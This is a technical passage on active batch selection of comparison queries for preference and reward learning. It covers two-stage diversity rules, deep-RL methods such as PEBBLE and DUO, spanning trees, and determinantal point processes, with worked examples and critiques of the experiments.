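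The PreferenceEKF experiments covered 12 simulated control tasks, including walking, twirling a pen and navigating mazes. Each method chose 60 comparisons from a pool of 150,000, one at a time, and simulated annotators answered incorrectly roughly 5–15% of the time. PreferenceEKF predicted held-out preferences better than an ensemble of five networks and ran about five times faster. It also beat dropout and a Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian around the trained weights. Its accuracy was on par with last-layer MCMC, which samples only the network's final layer by a random walk, but it took 12 minutes compared with 13 hours for MCMC.

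Better uncertainty estimates did not make choosing the questions more worthwhile. Zhou and Biyik ran every method with both chosen and random queries and compared the areas under the learning curves:

| Method | Advantage of chosen over random queries | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.12 | < 0.001 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.04 | 0.011 |
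| Last-layer MCMC | 0.03 | < 0.001 |

Zhou and Biyik conclude that PreferenceEKF performs only as well with chosen queries as with random ones. The ensemble gained the most from chosen queries but still performed worse than PreferenceEKF. One possible reason for the difference in gains is that a model that learns well from random queries has less room to improve. With labels from real crowd workers, no method did better with chosen queries than with random ones. Zhou and Biyik suspect that the workers had different preferences, which a belief with a single peak can't represent.

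PreferenceEKF is attractive for choosing batches because it can supply many samples. With five networks, the estimated joint gain can be at most 2.3 bits, while with 100 samples it can reach 6.6. But the experiments did not select batches, and the calibration tests checked predictions one question at a time, so they would miss the kind of false correlation that caused the error with the second passenger ensemble. Zhou and Biyik list uncertainty about joint predictions as future work, and say it is unclear whether the approach will scale to reward models as large as those used for chatbots.

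## Keeping the informative questions, then spreading them out

Joint selection needs samples of w that show which uncertainties go together, and small ensembles can get this wrong. A simpler recipe uses only each query's own score and a measure of distance between queries. Bıyık and Sadigh introduced it in 2018, in the paper behind the Stanford ILIAD blog post. It has two stages:

1. Score every query in the pool separately and keep the N highest scorers.
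2. From this shortlist, choose k queries that lie far apart.

The Stanford ILIAD experiments used a pool of 500,000 queries, a shortlist of 200 and batches of 10. The distance between two queries is the Euclidean distance between their feature differences ψ. Two queries with almost the same ψ pose almost the same trade-off, so the system can treat a short distance as a sign of redundancy instead of calculating redundancy directly.

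Using feature differences protects the recipe from one of the errors that affect joint selection. They don't depend on the ensemble, so a false correlation between caution and a preference for motorways can't make the road-type query look like a repeat of the comfort query.

The shortlist size N controls the balance between score and variety. If N equals k, the second stage must keep the whole shortlist, so the result is top-k selection. If N equals the size of the pool, the first stage removes nothing, and the batch depends mostly on distance.

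### Four rules for the second stage

Top-k selection ignores distance. It costs nothing beyond the scores, but it lets near-copies into the batch together.

Medoid selection divides the shortlist into k clusters and takes one query from each. The clustering algorithm, k-medoids, starts with k queries as provisional centres and assigns every other query to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the medoid, the cluster member with the smallest average distance to the rest, and repeats both steps until nothing changes.

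The better-known k-means algorithm is faster than k-medoids, but its centres are averages, whereas a medoid is always a real query. The average of ψ = (1, −2) and ψ = (3, 0) is (2, −1), and there may be no two routes that differ in exactly that way. Biyik and colleagues note that fast approximations to k-medoids exist, and a shortlist of 200 is small enough that the difference in speed matters little.

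Medoid selection ignores the scores after the first stage, so the query at the centre of a cluster may be the least informative one in it, and the batch can leave out the highest-scoring query in the pool.

Boundary medoid selection keeps only the queries on the boundary of the shortlist's convex hull, then runs k-medoids on them. The convex hull is the smallest convex shape that contains every query in the shortlist. In two dimensions, it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around pins. Bıyık and colleagues warn in their *APReL* paper that there isn't always an efficient way to find the hull. The rule also needs each query to have a position in a Euclidean space, while medoid selection and successive elimination need only the distances between queries.

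This rule depends heavily on the number of features. With very few, the boundary may hold fewer than k queries (on a line, it has only two points). In high dimensions, nearly every point is on the boundary. Biyik and colleagues present a large number of dimensions as helpful because most clusters will then have members on the boundary, but it also means that the hull step filters out very little. Among 200 points drawn from a Gaussian distribution in 30 dimensions, fewer than one on average falls inside the hull. From 199 dimensions upwards, none do, barring exact coincidences. The hull step would therefore remove nothing from a shortlist of 200 queries described by the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B, and the rule would reduce to plain medoid selection.

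Successive elimination finds the two closest queries in the shortlist, deletes the one with the lower score, and repeats until k are left. Bıyık and Sadigh relate choosing a batch to max-sum diversification, the problem of choosing k points with the greatest average distance between them. That problem is NP-hard and doesn't take the scores into account.

To choose a batch of two from the three passenger queries in the previous section, successive elimination would delete the near-copy and keep the comfort and road-type queries. Joint selection chose the same batch but had to compute joint probabilities to do so. In the simulations in the next section, successive elimination did best of these four rules and top-k selection did worst.

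However, the distance between questions does not reflect how noisy the answers are. Successive elimination would remove a repeated question even when the answers are so noisy that asking it again would be more useful than asking a new one.

### A remote question with a low score

Successive elimination can also keep a question that is hardly worth asking. Suppose four queries lie along a line and the batch has room for two:

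| Position | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The closest pair is at 0 and 0.1, so the rule deletes the query at 0.1, which has the lower score. The closest remaining pair is at 0 and 1, so the rule deletes the query at 1, leaving those at 0 and 3. The query at 3 has the lowest score of all, but the rule never compared that score with any other, because two other queries were always closer together.

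The other distance-based rules keep it too. Here is what each rule chooses from all four queries, and what it chooses if a first stage with N = 3 has already removed the lowest scorer:

| Rule | Chosen from all four | Chosen from the best three |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 0 and 0.1 | 0 and 0.1 |
| Medoids | 0.1 and 3 | 1, with either 0 or 0.1 |
| Boundary medoids | 0 and 3 | 0 and 1 |
| Successive elimination | 0 and 3 | 0 and 1 |

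Medoid selection does worst on the full set. It groups the first three queries together and takes the middle one, so it drops the best query and keeps the worst.

The first stage shortlists a remote query only if its score ranks high enough, which in the 2018 experiments meant the top 0.04% of the pool. This is a strong safeguard when the pool contains plenty of informative queries, but a rank cut-off guarantees no minimum score. If only 50 queries in the pool are informative, a shortlist of 200 will include 150 that are not, and the remote ones among them are the hardest to eliminate.

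A shortlist can also be too uniform. If the pool contains 300 near-copies of the best query, they could take all 200 places, and no rule in the second stage could then produce a varied batch. A larger N would help but also let in less informative queries.

### What the 2018 theorem guarantees

The Stanford ILIAD paper includes a convergence theorem for top-k selection and successive elimination. The theorem applies to volume removal, the older score, and ignores sampling and optimisation errors. For any small ε, both rules remove at least 1 − ε times as much volume as the best adaptive strategy does, given k ln(1/ε) times as many queries.

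The proof starts from an earlier result by Sadigh and colleagues about asking one query at a time. Always asking the highest-scoring query achieves the same fraction with ln(1/ε) times as many queries as the best adaptive strategy. Both batch rules keep the highest-scoring query, because they drop a query only in favour of one that scores higher. Every batch therefore contains the query that one-at-a-time selection would ask. The proof then assumes that the other k − 1 answers remove no volume.

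This makes the guarantee very weak. Suppose the best adaptive strategy asks 5 questions. To be sure of removing 95% as much volume, one-at-a-time selection needs about 15 questions, and either batch rule needs about 150 in batches of ten. The same guarantee would hold if nine of the ten questions in every batch were copies of the first, so it gives no reason to prefer successive elimination to top-k selection, or to want a varied batch. It also doesn't cover the two medoid rules, which can drop the best question, although both clearly beat top-k selection in one of the paper's simulations.

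The choice of score further weakens the theorem's guarantee. A choice between two identical routes maximises volume removal, so a system that asked only such questions would satisfy the theorem without learning anything.

### What the 2018 objective measures

The same paper defines the ideal batch as the one that maximises H(y₁, …, yₖ | w), the joint entropy of the answers given w. Read literally, this is the expected noise in the answers. Because answers are independent once w is known, the joint entropy is a sum of separate terms, one per query, so the objective can't penalise overlap between queries. Taking the k queries with the noisiest answers would maximise it exactly, without clustering or elimination.

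It would also favour the wrong questions. In the first example with the cautious and hurried passengers, ranking the three queries by answer noise reverses their ranking by information gain. Ten choices between identical routes would score 10 bits, the maximum for a batch of ten.

Bıyık and Sadigh probably meant the joint entropy of the answers under the current belief, without fixing w. This entropy falls when questions overlap. But ten choices between identical routes would still score 10 bits, the maximum for ten binary answers, because each answer would be a fair coin toss. Subtracting the entropy with w fixed from the joint entropy gives joint information gain, which penalises both overlap and noise. Bıyık and colleagues use it as the objective in their 2024 journal version, which defines the four rules using single-query information gain. The wording of the 2018 objective did not affect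 that year's experiments, because the system scored queries by volume removal.

### Ten people, 150 questions per task

Both versions of the paper report a study in which ten people, none of whom had used the simulators before, answered 150 questions about driving and 150 about a robot that tosses an object towards two baskets. Successive elimination chose the questions in batches of 10, using volume removal as the score.

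On the driving task, most participants ended up with similar weights, unsurprisingly given the instructions to favor safe and efficient driving. Two differed on collisions. One preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road, and the other regarded some collisions as near-misses, acceptable for the sake of speed. The estimates of these two participants' weights were also less certain.

The tossing task allowed more varied preferences, because participants could choose either basket as the target. Three preferred the nearer one. Some who preferred the farther basket would rather see a long throw that missed than a throw into the nearer one, because the long throw was at least an attempt at their target. A few weren't sure how to judge throws that landed between the baskets, and the system remained less certain about their preferences.

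Bıyık and Sadigh judged 70 questions enough for sensible driving and 100 enough for reasonable results in tossing. The study shows that the procedure can recover recognisable differences between people from noisy answers. But it had no comparison method, so it cannot show whether random questions or top-k selection would have needed more than 70. It also did not test, on people, the version of successive elimination that scores questions by information gain.

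### Spreading out queries in deep reinforcement learning

In deep reinforcement learning, an agent practises a task while a neural reward model learns from comparisons between short clips of the agent's behaviour, which are labelled in periodic batches. This setting has no hand-designed features, so it is less obvious how to measure the distance between two queries. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) finds that methods rarely account for batch diversity, because of the computation involved.

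*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), a widely used method of this kind, instead makes the pool of clips more varied. Before asking any questions, the agent explores on its own and earns a reward for reaching states far from those it has already visited. The first clips therefore show a range of behaviours rather than the aimless movements of an untrained agent. On Quadruped, where a simulated four-legged robot learns to walk, this exploration sped up learning and improved the final result.

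Lee and colleagues tested uniform random sampling and two forms of top-k selection for choosing questions. One form scored pairs by disagreement, the variance of the predictions across three reward networks, and the other by predictive entropy. Both beat random sampling on Quadruped, but neither helped on two simpler walking and running tasks. *LEMUR* (2026), which learns from teachers with conflicting preferences, reports only a modest gain from choosing high-entropy pairs. It concludes that the amount of behaviour each query covers matters more than which clips the system selects.

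Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) directly tested spreading out the batch in *B-Pref*, a benchmark with simulated teachers. They used k-centre coverage, which chooses k queries to minimise the largest distance from any candidate to its nearest chosen query. Finding the best set is hard, so they built it greedily. The usual greedy method repeatedly adds the candidate farthest from everything chosen so far. They also tested two hybrids that shortlisted the most uncertain pairs, by disagreement or by entropy, before applying k-centre coverage, following the same two-stage approach as Bıyık and Sadigh.

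On Quadruped, disagreement alone and entropy alone did better over ten runs than the other schemes, including the hybrids. The coverage-based schemes were no better than uniform sampling and took longer to select queries. Disagreement and entropy still did best when the teacher could call two clips equally good, although the teacher gave this reply more often for the pairs they selected.

The distance measure is one possible reason. Lee and colleagues joined the states from both clips in each query, 100 states in total for Quadruped, and took the Euclidean distance between queries. Two clips of the same gait can be far apart on this measure if one starts half a step later, even though a teacher would judge them alike. The order of the clips also affects the distance, so two queries that offer nearly the same choice can be far apart if their clips are in opposite orders. Lee and colleagues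 expect order to matter little because a random draw will rarely produce the same two clips in reverse order, but this reasoning doesn't cover pairs that are only similar.

The k-centre rule may also cause the problem, because it selects remote points. In the four-query example, it would choose the query at 3. A shortlist reduces this risk but does not remove it.

*Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) used top-k selection by disagreement in all its experiments because this method had most reliably produced the best policies in the benchmark.

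Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DUO*, returned to clustering with a different measure of distance. Their method chooses each batch in three steps:

1. Draw past trajectories at random, favouring those that the agent's current policy would be likely to produce, and pair up clips from them.
2. Discard any pair on which all the reward networks predict the same winner. Rank the rest by the gap between the highest and lowest predicted chance that one clip wins, and keep the top ones.
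3. Describe each remaining pair by the difference in predicted reward at every time step. Group these sequences with k-means and ask the query closest to the centre of each group.

A k-means centre may not match any real query, so the system uses the real query nearest to it. The system chooses the number of clusters with the elbow method, which stops adding clusters once another would barely make them tighter, so a redundant shortlist leads to a smaller batch.

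Feng and colleagues chose predicted rewards because trajectories that look very different can have similar value. A batch spread over raw states might contain many questions about different ways of falling over. However, predicted rewards can hide differences that the model has not yet learned to reward. If the reward networks give no weight to caution, a question about caution may look the same as one that doesn't involve it. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that predicted rewards may ignore some features.

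They tested the method with scripted teachers on three locomotion and four robotic manipulation tasks, with five runs each, against PEBBLE and four of its successors. It did best on most tasks but slightly worse than one of the other methods, QPA, on a running task. On a door-opening task, all the methods reached a similar level, but this one learned faster and needed only about 2,760 queries, while the others used almost their whole query budget. Removing any one of the three components made the results worse, which supports the diversity filter more directly than the comparison with other methods.

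Some of the advantage may come from timing. Smaller batches make the same budget last longer, so more of the questions are about a better-trained agent's behaviour. When Feng and colleagues lengthened the other methods' schedules on Quadruped to match, all of those methods improved, although DUO still did best.

In another test, one person who already knew the task answered 150 questions for each of two agents, to teach a four-legged robot to stand and wave its right hind leg. The agent trained with DUO succeeded in all ten trials, while the one trained with PEBBLE hardly managed to stand. The difference is striking, but it comes from one teacher and one training run per method. The test also compares the complete methods, so it doesn't isolate the effect of clustering.

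### Spanning trees for ranking a fixed set of items

Some systems compare the same items repeatedly to estimate a separate score for each one, as when viewers rank 60 versions of an image by quality. In this setting, a batch can avoid redundancy without any measure of distance between questions.

*Hybrid-MST* (Li, Mantiuk and colleagues, 2018) treats the items as points in a network and each possible comparison as a link between two of them. It weights each link by the inverse of its estimated information gain. The batch is the minimum spanning tree, the set of n − 1 links that connects all n items with the lowest total weight.

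One way to build the tree is to take pairs in order of information gain, highest first, as in top-k selection, but skip any pair that would close a loop. The resulting tree has the largest total gain of any spanning tree.

Suppose the items are P, Q, R and S, and the gains are 0.9 for P–Q, 0.8 for Q–R, 0.7 for P–R, 0.2 for R–S and less for the other two pairs. The top three pairs form a loop among P, Q and R and leave out S. The spanning tree includes R–S instead of P–R, so every item is compared at least once.

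Loops are a natural place to look for redundancy. In the earlier example with three items, leaving out one of the three comparisons breaks the loop and cuts the redundancy from 0.415 bits to 0.082. Some redundancy remains even in a tree, because two comparisons that share an item still overlap a little.

Li and colleagues compared the tree with asking about the single most informative pair each time. They simulated sets of 10 to 40 items and voters who gave the wrong answer 10% to 40% of the time, and repeated each test 100 times. Choosing one pair at a time generally did better until there had been enough comparisons to cover every pair once, which is n(n − 1)/2 for n items, or 780 for 40 items. Beyond that point the tree did better, especially when voters made many mistakes. The final method therefore starts with single pairs and then switches to trees, so annotators can't work in parallel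 during the early stage.

In a further simulation with 60 items and a 10% error rate, the hybrid method estimated the scores more accurately than five alternatives, except when there were few comparisons. In that case, a method called Hodge-active estimated the scores slightly more accurately and was also the best at recovering the order of the items. The hybrid method caught up on ordering as the number of comparisons grew.

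Mikhailiuk, Wilmot and colleagues (2020), in *Active Sampling for Pairwise Comparisons via Approximate Message Passing*, kept the tree but changed how the system calculates information gain. Their method, ASAP, re-estimates every score from all the answers so far, whereas most earlier methods updated only the two compared items as a shortcut. Updating every score matters because if Q has already beaten R, evidence that P beats Q also raises P's position relative to R. To save time, ASAP calculates the gain mainly for pairs whose outcome is uncertain, but includes at least one pair for every item.

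ASAP estimated scores more accurately than the existing methods, including Hybrid-MST, on simulated data and on real judgements of image and video quality. ASAP and Hybrid-MST both use spanning trees, so the tree alone can't explain the improvement over Hybrid-MST. Mikhailiuk and colleagues attribute it to the full update, and found that the shortcut led to worse choices as the number of comparisons grew.

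They also value the tree because it includes every item at least once per batch, so none is neglected. But it doesn't limit how many times an item can appear. In a star-shaped tree, one item appears in all n − 1 comparisons and every other item appears only once.

Spanning trees are useful only when items recur. In a pool of randomly generated trajectory pairs, hardly any trajectory appears twice, so there are no loops to avoid and the rule would choose the same queries as top-k selection. With chatbot data, people don't normally compare replies to different prompts, so each prompt would need its own tree. ActiveUltraFeedback has 30 replies per prompt, so each tree would require 29 comparisons, but the system collects only one per prompt.

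## Determinantal point processes: one score for quality and variety

The two-stage recipe considers score first and distance second, so it can't give up a little of one to gain a lot of the other. A determinantal point process (DPP) combines both in a single number for the whole batch. It is a probability distribution over subsets of a pool, and it gives higher probability to subsets of dissimilar, high-scoring items.

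Physicists introduced DPPs to describe fermions, particles that can't share the same state. *Faster Greedy MAP Inference for Determinantal Point Processes* (2017) lists later uses in machine learning, including text summaries and human pose detection. *Batch Active Learning Using Determinantal Point Processes* (Bıyık, Anari and colleagues, 2019) used DPPs to choose batches of examples to label. Bıyık and colleagues then made DPPs the main method in their 2024 paper on comparison queries.

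### The determinant of two queries

A DPP starts from a kernel L, a square table with one row and one column for each query in the pool. The probability of drawing a set A is proportional to det(L_A), the determinant of the block of L that holds only A's rows and columns. For two queries, this is

det = L₁₁L₂₂ − L₁₂²

The first term grows with the quality of the two queries, and the second, which is subtracted, grows with their similarity. A plain DPP can draw sets of any size, so the researchers choose batches with a k-DPP, a variant that draws sets of exactly k queries.

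The kernel in both papers combines each query's score q, such as its information gain, with a similarity S:

L_ij = q_i^(γ/α) · S_ij · q_j^(γ/α)

S_ij = exp(−‖ψ_i − ψ_j‖² / 2σ²)

The similarity is 1 when two queries have the same feature difference ψ, and it falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width σ sets how fast it falls. The exponent γ controls how much the scores matter, and α controls how strongly the DPP prefers variety. For two queries, the determinant becomes

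det = (q₁q₂)^(2γ/α) · (1 − S₁₂²)

Suppose we must choose between two pairs of queries. Pair 1 has the better scores, but its queries are nearly identical. Pair 2 includes a lower-scoring query about something else.

| | Scores | Similarity | Determinant at γ/α = 1 | Determinant at γ/α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.064 | 0.0119 |
| Pair 2 | 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.289 | 0.0021 |

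The pair with the larger determinant changes from pair 2, which is more varied, to pair 1, which has higher quality, when γ/α rises past about 2.9. Pair 2's determinant is 4.5 times as large as pair 1's at γ/α = 1, while pair 1's is 5.7 times as large at γ/α = 5.

Each query can also be pictured as an arrow whose length reflects its score, with similar queries pointing in similar directions. As Bıyık and colleagues note in the 2019 preprint, the determinant is the square of the volume that the arrows span (the 2024 paper's notation is less precise here). For two arrows, this volume is the area of a parallelogram. The arrows in pair 1 are only 18° apart, so their parallelogram is long and thin. Those in pair 2 are 84° apart and span more than twice the area, although one of them is shorter.

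The determinant avoids both mistakes in the earlier example with four reliable questions. Pairing A with its near-copy A′ gives a determinant close to 0 because the two are so alike. Pairing A with C, whose answer is already known, gives exactly 0 because C's score is 0. Pairing A with B gives about 0.66, so the DPP ranks the most informative batch highest.

A DPP also copes with the remote, low-scoring query that successive elimination kept. Those four queries were at positions 0, 0.1, 1 and 3, with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1. With σ = 1 and γ/α = 1, the pair at 0 and 1 has the largest determinant, 0.046, compared with 0.008 for the pair at 0 and 3 and 0.005 for the near-copies at 0 and 0.1. The query at 3 doesn't have to be removed in a first stage, because its low score reduces the determinant of every pair that contains it. The result still depends on σ. With σ = 0.1, two queries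 0.1 apart count as fairly different, and the DPP picks the near-copies.

### Separating quality from variety

Taking the logarithm splits the determinant of a batch of any size into two parts:

log det(L_A) = 2(γ/α) · Σ log q_i + log det(S_A)

The sum runs over the queries in the batch. The first part depends only on their scores and the second only on their similarities. *Learning Determinantal Point Processes* (2012) uses this kind of split to model quality and similarity separately and then combine them.

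If γ is 0, scores have no effect and the DPP selects only for variety. If γ/α is very large, the first part dominates and the best batch is the one top-k selection would choose, provided that batch contains no exact duplicates. Multiplying every score by the same number adds the same amount to the first part for every batch of size k, so it makes no difference whether information is measured in bits or in other units.

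With three or more queries, the second part is more than a list of penalties for similar pairs. For three queries with similarities a, b and c,

det(S_A) = 1 − a² − b² − c² + 2abc

If all three are near-copies with a similarity of 0.95, the pairwise penalties alone would give −1.71. The last term raises the total to 0.007. The determinant of a kernel like this cannot be negative, so the DPP avoids the over-subtraction that spoiled the pairwise correction to BatchBALD on larger batches.

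The exponent α comes from a generalised DPP, in which the probability of a batch is proportional to det(L_A)^α. Substituting the kernel gives

P(A) ∝ (Π q_i)^(2γ) · det(S_A)^α

Raising every determinant to the same power doesn't change which one is largest, so the most probable batch depends only on the ratio γ/α. Bıyık and colleagues say that α is irrelevant to finding this batch. Strictly, α still appears in the kernel, but changing it there has the same effect as changing γ, so only one of them is needed. Bıyık's version of the algorithm leaves α out.

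A DPP without an explicit weighting parameter still sets a trade-off between quality and diversity. In *Multiple-criteria Based Active Learning with Fixed-size Determinantal Point Processes*, Zhan, Li and Chan (2021) use a k-DPP to choose examples for classifiers and argue that a DPP can balance the two without the extra weighting parameter in the 2019 method. But leaving γ and α out of the kernel above fixes their ratio at 1. The trade-off then depends on the choice of score. Scoring queries by the square of their information gain, for example, gives the same batches as using information gain with a ratio of 2.

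### Drawing a batch or taking the most probable one

A system can draw a batch at random from the DPP or look for its mode, the single most probable batch. When it draws at random, the sizes of γ and α matter, not just their ratio. If the two pairs in the first table were the only options, a DPP with γ = α = 1 would draw pair 2 with probability 82%. Doubling both γ and α would keep their ratio the same but raise that probability to 95%.

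The usual way to draw a batch approximately is to start from a likely one and repeatedly swap one query for another. Researchers have proved that this works quickly for α up to 1. *Some Inapproximability Results of MAP Inference and Exponentiated Determinantal Point Processes* (Ohsaka, 2021) proves that efficient sampling is impossible in general once α reaches 10 to the power of 10¹³, assuming standard conjectures about computation. Neither result covers the values in between, including the α = 4 that the 2019 team used in one experiment.

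Bıyık and colleagues prefer the mode to a random sample because it is faster to find. Their sampler starts by searching for the mode, so stopping there avoids the swaps that would follow. Over 100 runs of a simple classification task with 1,000 points and two classes, the two methods had very similar accuracy.

### Searching for the mode

Finding the mode exactly is NP-hard, and even approximating it closely is hard in the worst case. For some constant c > 0, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a determinant within a factor of 2^(ck) of the best unless P = NP.

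The simplest approximation is greedy search, which starts with the highest-scoring query and repeatedly adds whichever query makes the determinant largest. Geometrically, each step adds the query whose arrow is longest after removing the part that lies along arrows already in the batch.

Greedy search can go wrong when its first choice is in the middle of the pool. Suppose three queries lie at 0, 1 and 2, with scores of 0.8, 0.85 and 0.8, and σ = γ/α = 1. Greedy search takes the middle query and then one of the others, which gives a determinant of 0.292. The two outer queries would have given 0.402.

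The proven guarantee is much weaker than that example suggests. For a batch of size k, the greedy determinant is within a factor of k^O(k) of the best, and Ohsaka gives the more precise bound of (k!)². For a batch of ten, Ohsaka's bound is about 1.3 × 10¹³.

The 63% guarantee for greedy selection on joint information gain doesn't carry over to the log-determinant. The log-determinant is submodular, but the guarantee also requires that adding a query never lowers it, which holds when the smallest eigenvalue of L is at least 1. This kernel almost never meets that condition because a comparison gains at most 1 bit. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant can raise the eigenvalues enough without changing the batch, but much of the value covered by the guarantee then comes from the constant. Even then, as Ohsaka points out, being within some factor of the best log-determinant doesn't imply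 being within that factor of the best determinant.

Bıyık, Anari and their colleagues also developed a method with a better guarantee, which they named maximum coordinate rounding:

1. Give each query a share between 0 and k, with the shares adding up to k. A batch's weight is its determinant multiplied by the shares of its members. Choose the shares that make the total weight of all possible batches as large as possible.
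2. Put the query with the largest share in the batch.
3. Adjust the DPP to take account of that query, and repeat for the remaining k − 1 places.

Allowing fractional shares turns an intractable search into a problem with a single peak, which standard methods can find. The proof shows that each pick loses at most a factor of e, so the final determinant is within a factor of e^k of the best. For ten queries, that factor is about 22,000, which is far better than the greedy bound but still loose.

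The gap seems much smaller in practice. Bıyık and colleagues compared the two methods on sets of 200 random points, repeating each test 100 times. Rounding matched or beat greedy search in 93% of the runs with batches of 3 and 97% of those with batches of 20. All the points had equal quality scores, so the test didn't measure how well either method balances quality against variety. The team used greedy search in its main experiments because rounding takes much longer on large batches.

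Greedy search takes little compute because it only needs determinants of matrices no larger than 30 by 30, even for a batch of thirty comparisons. It doesn't have to list the possible patterns of answers, which an exact calculation of joint information gain would require.

### Taking earlier batches into account

A DPP can also avoid repeating queries from earlier batches if it is conditioned on including them in the set. The distribution over the remaining queries is still a DPP, with an adjusted kernel. For one earlier query and γ/α = 1, the adjustment reduces a new query's diagonal entry from q² to q²(1 − S²), where S is the similarity between the two queries. A similarity of 0.95 therefore reduces the entry by about 90%.

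Bıyık and colleagues used this in their classification experiments, conditioning on everything already labelled. They also drew a third of each batch from a second DPP that did not use the scores, in case the classifier made confident predictions in regions with no labelled data.

There is less reason to condition on earlier batches when the queries are comparisons. The system updates its belief after each batch, so a question whose answer has become predictable already gets a lower information gain. Conditioning would penalise the same overlap again, even if the earlier answer was noisy and worth checking. The preference-learning algorithm in Bıyık's thesis starts each batch from an empty set.

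### Setting σ and γ

Both parameters must be set before anyone has answered a question, and it isn't practical to repeat the whole process with the same person under different settings.

As a rule of thumb, the researchers set σ to the expected distance between the two nearest points when k points are scattered at random in a unit cube with one dimension per feature. A larger batch puts more points in the cube, so σ shrinks and queries must be closer together to count as repeats. The rule doesn't depend on how the shortlisted queries are spread out, and it makes sense only if the features vary on a scale of roughly 0 to 1. Distance between ψ vectors is also an imperfect measure of similarity, since swapping A and B flips the sign of ψ without changing the question.

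To choose γ, the 2019 team simulated 100 random reward functions per task and compared the learning curves. They settled on γ = 1 for a robot that tosses objects and for a simple linear system, 4 for a robot arm and 0 for driving. The differences were slight, and they found it hard to identify the best value. The 2024 experiments used γ = 1 throughout.

The shortlist may explain why γ mattered so little. The first stage keeps only 200 of the 100,000 queries for the DPP, so the remaining scores are probably close together. If the lowest score is 90% of the highest, replacing the best query with the worst reduces the determinant by only 19% at γ/α = 1. Replacing an unrelated query with a near-copy at a similarity of 0.95 reduces it by about 90%. Without a shortlist, γ could matter much more.

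The weak convergence theorem for top-k selection and successive elimination also covers the DPP, because greedy search always takes the highest-scoring query first. This reasoning fails at γ = 0, the value chosen for driving, because greedy search could then pick any query first.

### A stand-in for joint information gain

The determinant is a substitute for joint information gain, which remains the stated objective of Biyik and colleagues. The two would be closely related if the answers were jointly Gaussian with covariance matrix L, because their joint entropy would then be half the log-determinant of L plus a constant. (D-optimal design applies the same logic to the weights w.) But comparison answers are binary, and this kernel uses distances between questions instead of the model's predictions about which answers will agree.

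The difference is clearest when a question is repeated. When 30% of answers are wrong, joint information gain is higher for asking question A twice than for asking A and B. The DPP gives two identical questions a determinant of 0, so it chooses A and B at any error rate and any value of γ.

Adding a query with no value to a batch leaves the joint gain unchanged but reduces the determinant to 0. If fewer than k queries in the pool have a positive score, every batch of k has a determinant of 0 and the DPP can't rank the batches.

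In return, the DPP shares the two-stage recipe's protection against false correlations in a small ensemble, because both measure overlap by distance.

### The 2024 simulations

Biyik and colleagues ran the main test of the DPP on comparison queries, using simulations of five tasks: reaching with a robot arm (Fetch), driving (Driver), tossing an object into a basket (Tosser), landing a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and swimming (Swimmer). For each task, they built a pool of 500,000 queries from random actions and simulated 100 users, each with a random reward function, who answered without errors.

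Every method chose batches of 10 from a shortlist of 200. Each run had six batches, or nine on Lunar Lander, which has more features and is harder to learn. The team measured alignment, the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true weights, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. They tested every method on the same reward functions, so they compared the areas under the learning curves with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which is suitable for paired results.

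| Overall rank | Method | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | DPP mode, by greedy search | Behind successive elimination on Lunar Lander |
| 2 | Successive elimination | Best on Lunar Lander; level with simulated annealing on Driver |
| 3 | Simulated annealing on joint gain | Behind boundary medoids on Swimmer |
| 4 | Boundary medoids | Ahead of simulated annealing on Swimmer |
| 5 | Medoids | Level with top-k on Lunar Lander |
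| 6 | Top-k selection | |

On the other four tasks, the DPP beat every alternative with p < 0.005, so its advantage was consistent across reward functions, though not necessarily large.

The reason for the Lunar Lander result is unclear. The task has six features, while the others have three or four, so a σ set by rule of thumb and a γ fixed at 1 may have suited it less well. But the tasks differ in other ways, so one exception isn't enough to identify the cause.

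An earlier comparison, by Bıyık and colleagues in 2019, supports the ranking. They tested the DPP on four tasks with pools of 100,000 queries, using volume removal as the score. After 30 questions, the DPP significantly outperformed all four simpler rules on every task, except that successive elimination matched it on the linear system. The DPP's advantage therefore doesn't seem to depend on the choice of score.

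Simulated annealing, which came third, is a random search that keeps altering a candidate batch and sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck. Here it searched for the batch with the highest joint information gain, which the DPP only approximates. But the team limited its running time to that of the slowest of their own methods, because a long search would defeat the purpose of batching. The result shows that a good search using a substitute for joint gain can beat a hurried search using joint gain itself, but it doesn't show that joint gain is the worse target.

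The comparison did not include greedy selection on joint gain, as in BatchBALD, which is practical for batches of ten and would have been a stronger competitor. The results therefore show that the DPP is better than one quick way of attempting joint selection, but not whether it is better than joint selection itself.

The DPP needed only modest extra computation in the 2024 timings, where all the batch methods took between 2.8 and 3.7 seconds per query. But in Bıyık's earlier timings on the swimming task, the DPP took 10.8 seconds per query and the simpler rules took about 4. He therefore recommends the DPP when several people label in parallel and speed is less important.

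Using noiseless users made the methods easier to compare, but avoiding repeats also helps most when answers have no noise. Noisier answers would probably narrow the gap between the DPP and top-k selection, because repeats would then be more useful. The learning algorithm still assumed that users make mistakes, so its information-gain scores were reduced to account for noise that wasn't there.

The simulated users also had an advantage over real ones because their rewards were exact weighted sums of the features the system used to measure similarity, so the kernel included everything they cared about. The ten-person study described earlier used successive elimination to choose questions, so it doesn't show how well the DPP works with people.

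## Optimal design: choosing questions that pin down every direction

A DPP needs someone to set σ and γ, and its measure of overlap doesn't account for how people answer. Optimal design, the branch of statistics that deals with planning experiments, derives the balance between good questions and varied ones from the Bradley–Terry model. It aims to choose the batch whose answers will give the most precise estimate of w.

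### What a batch reveals about w

Fisher information measures how strongly the probability of an answer depends on w. Let p be the predicted chance that someone prefers A to B, and let y be 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. The log-probability of the answer is

log P(y) = y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)

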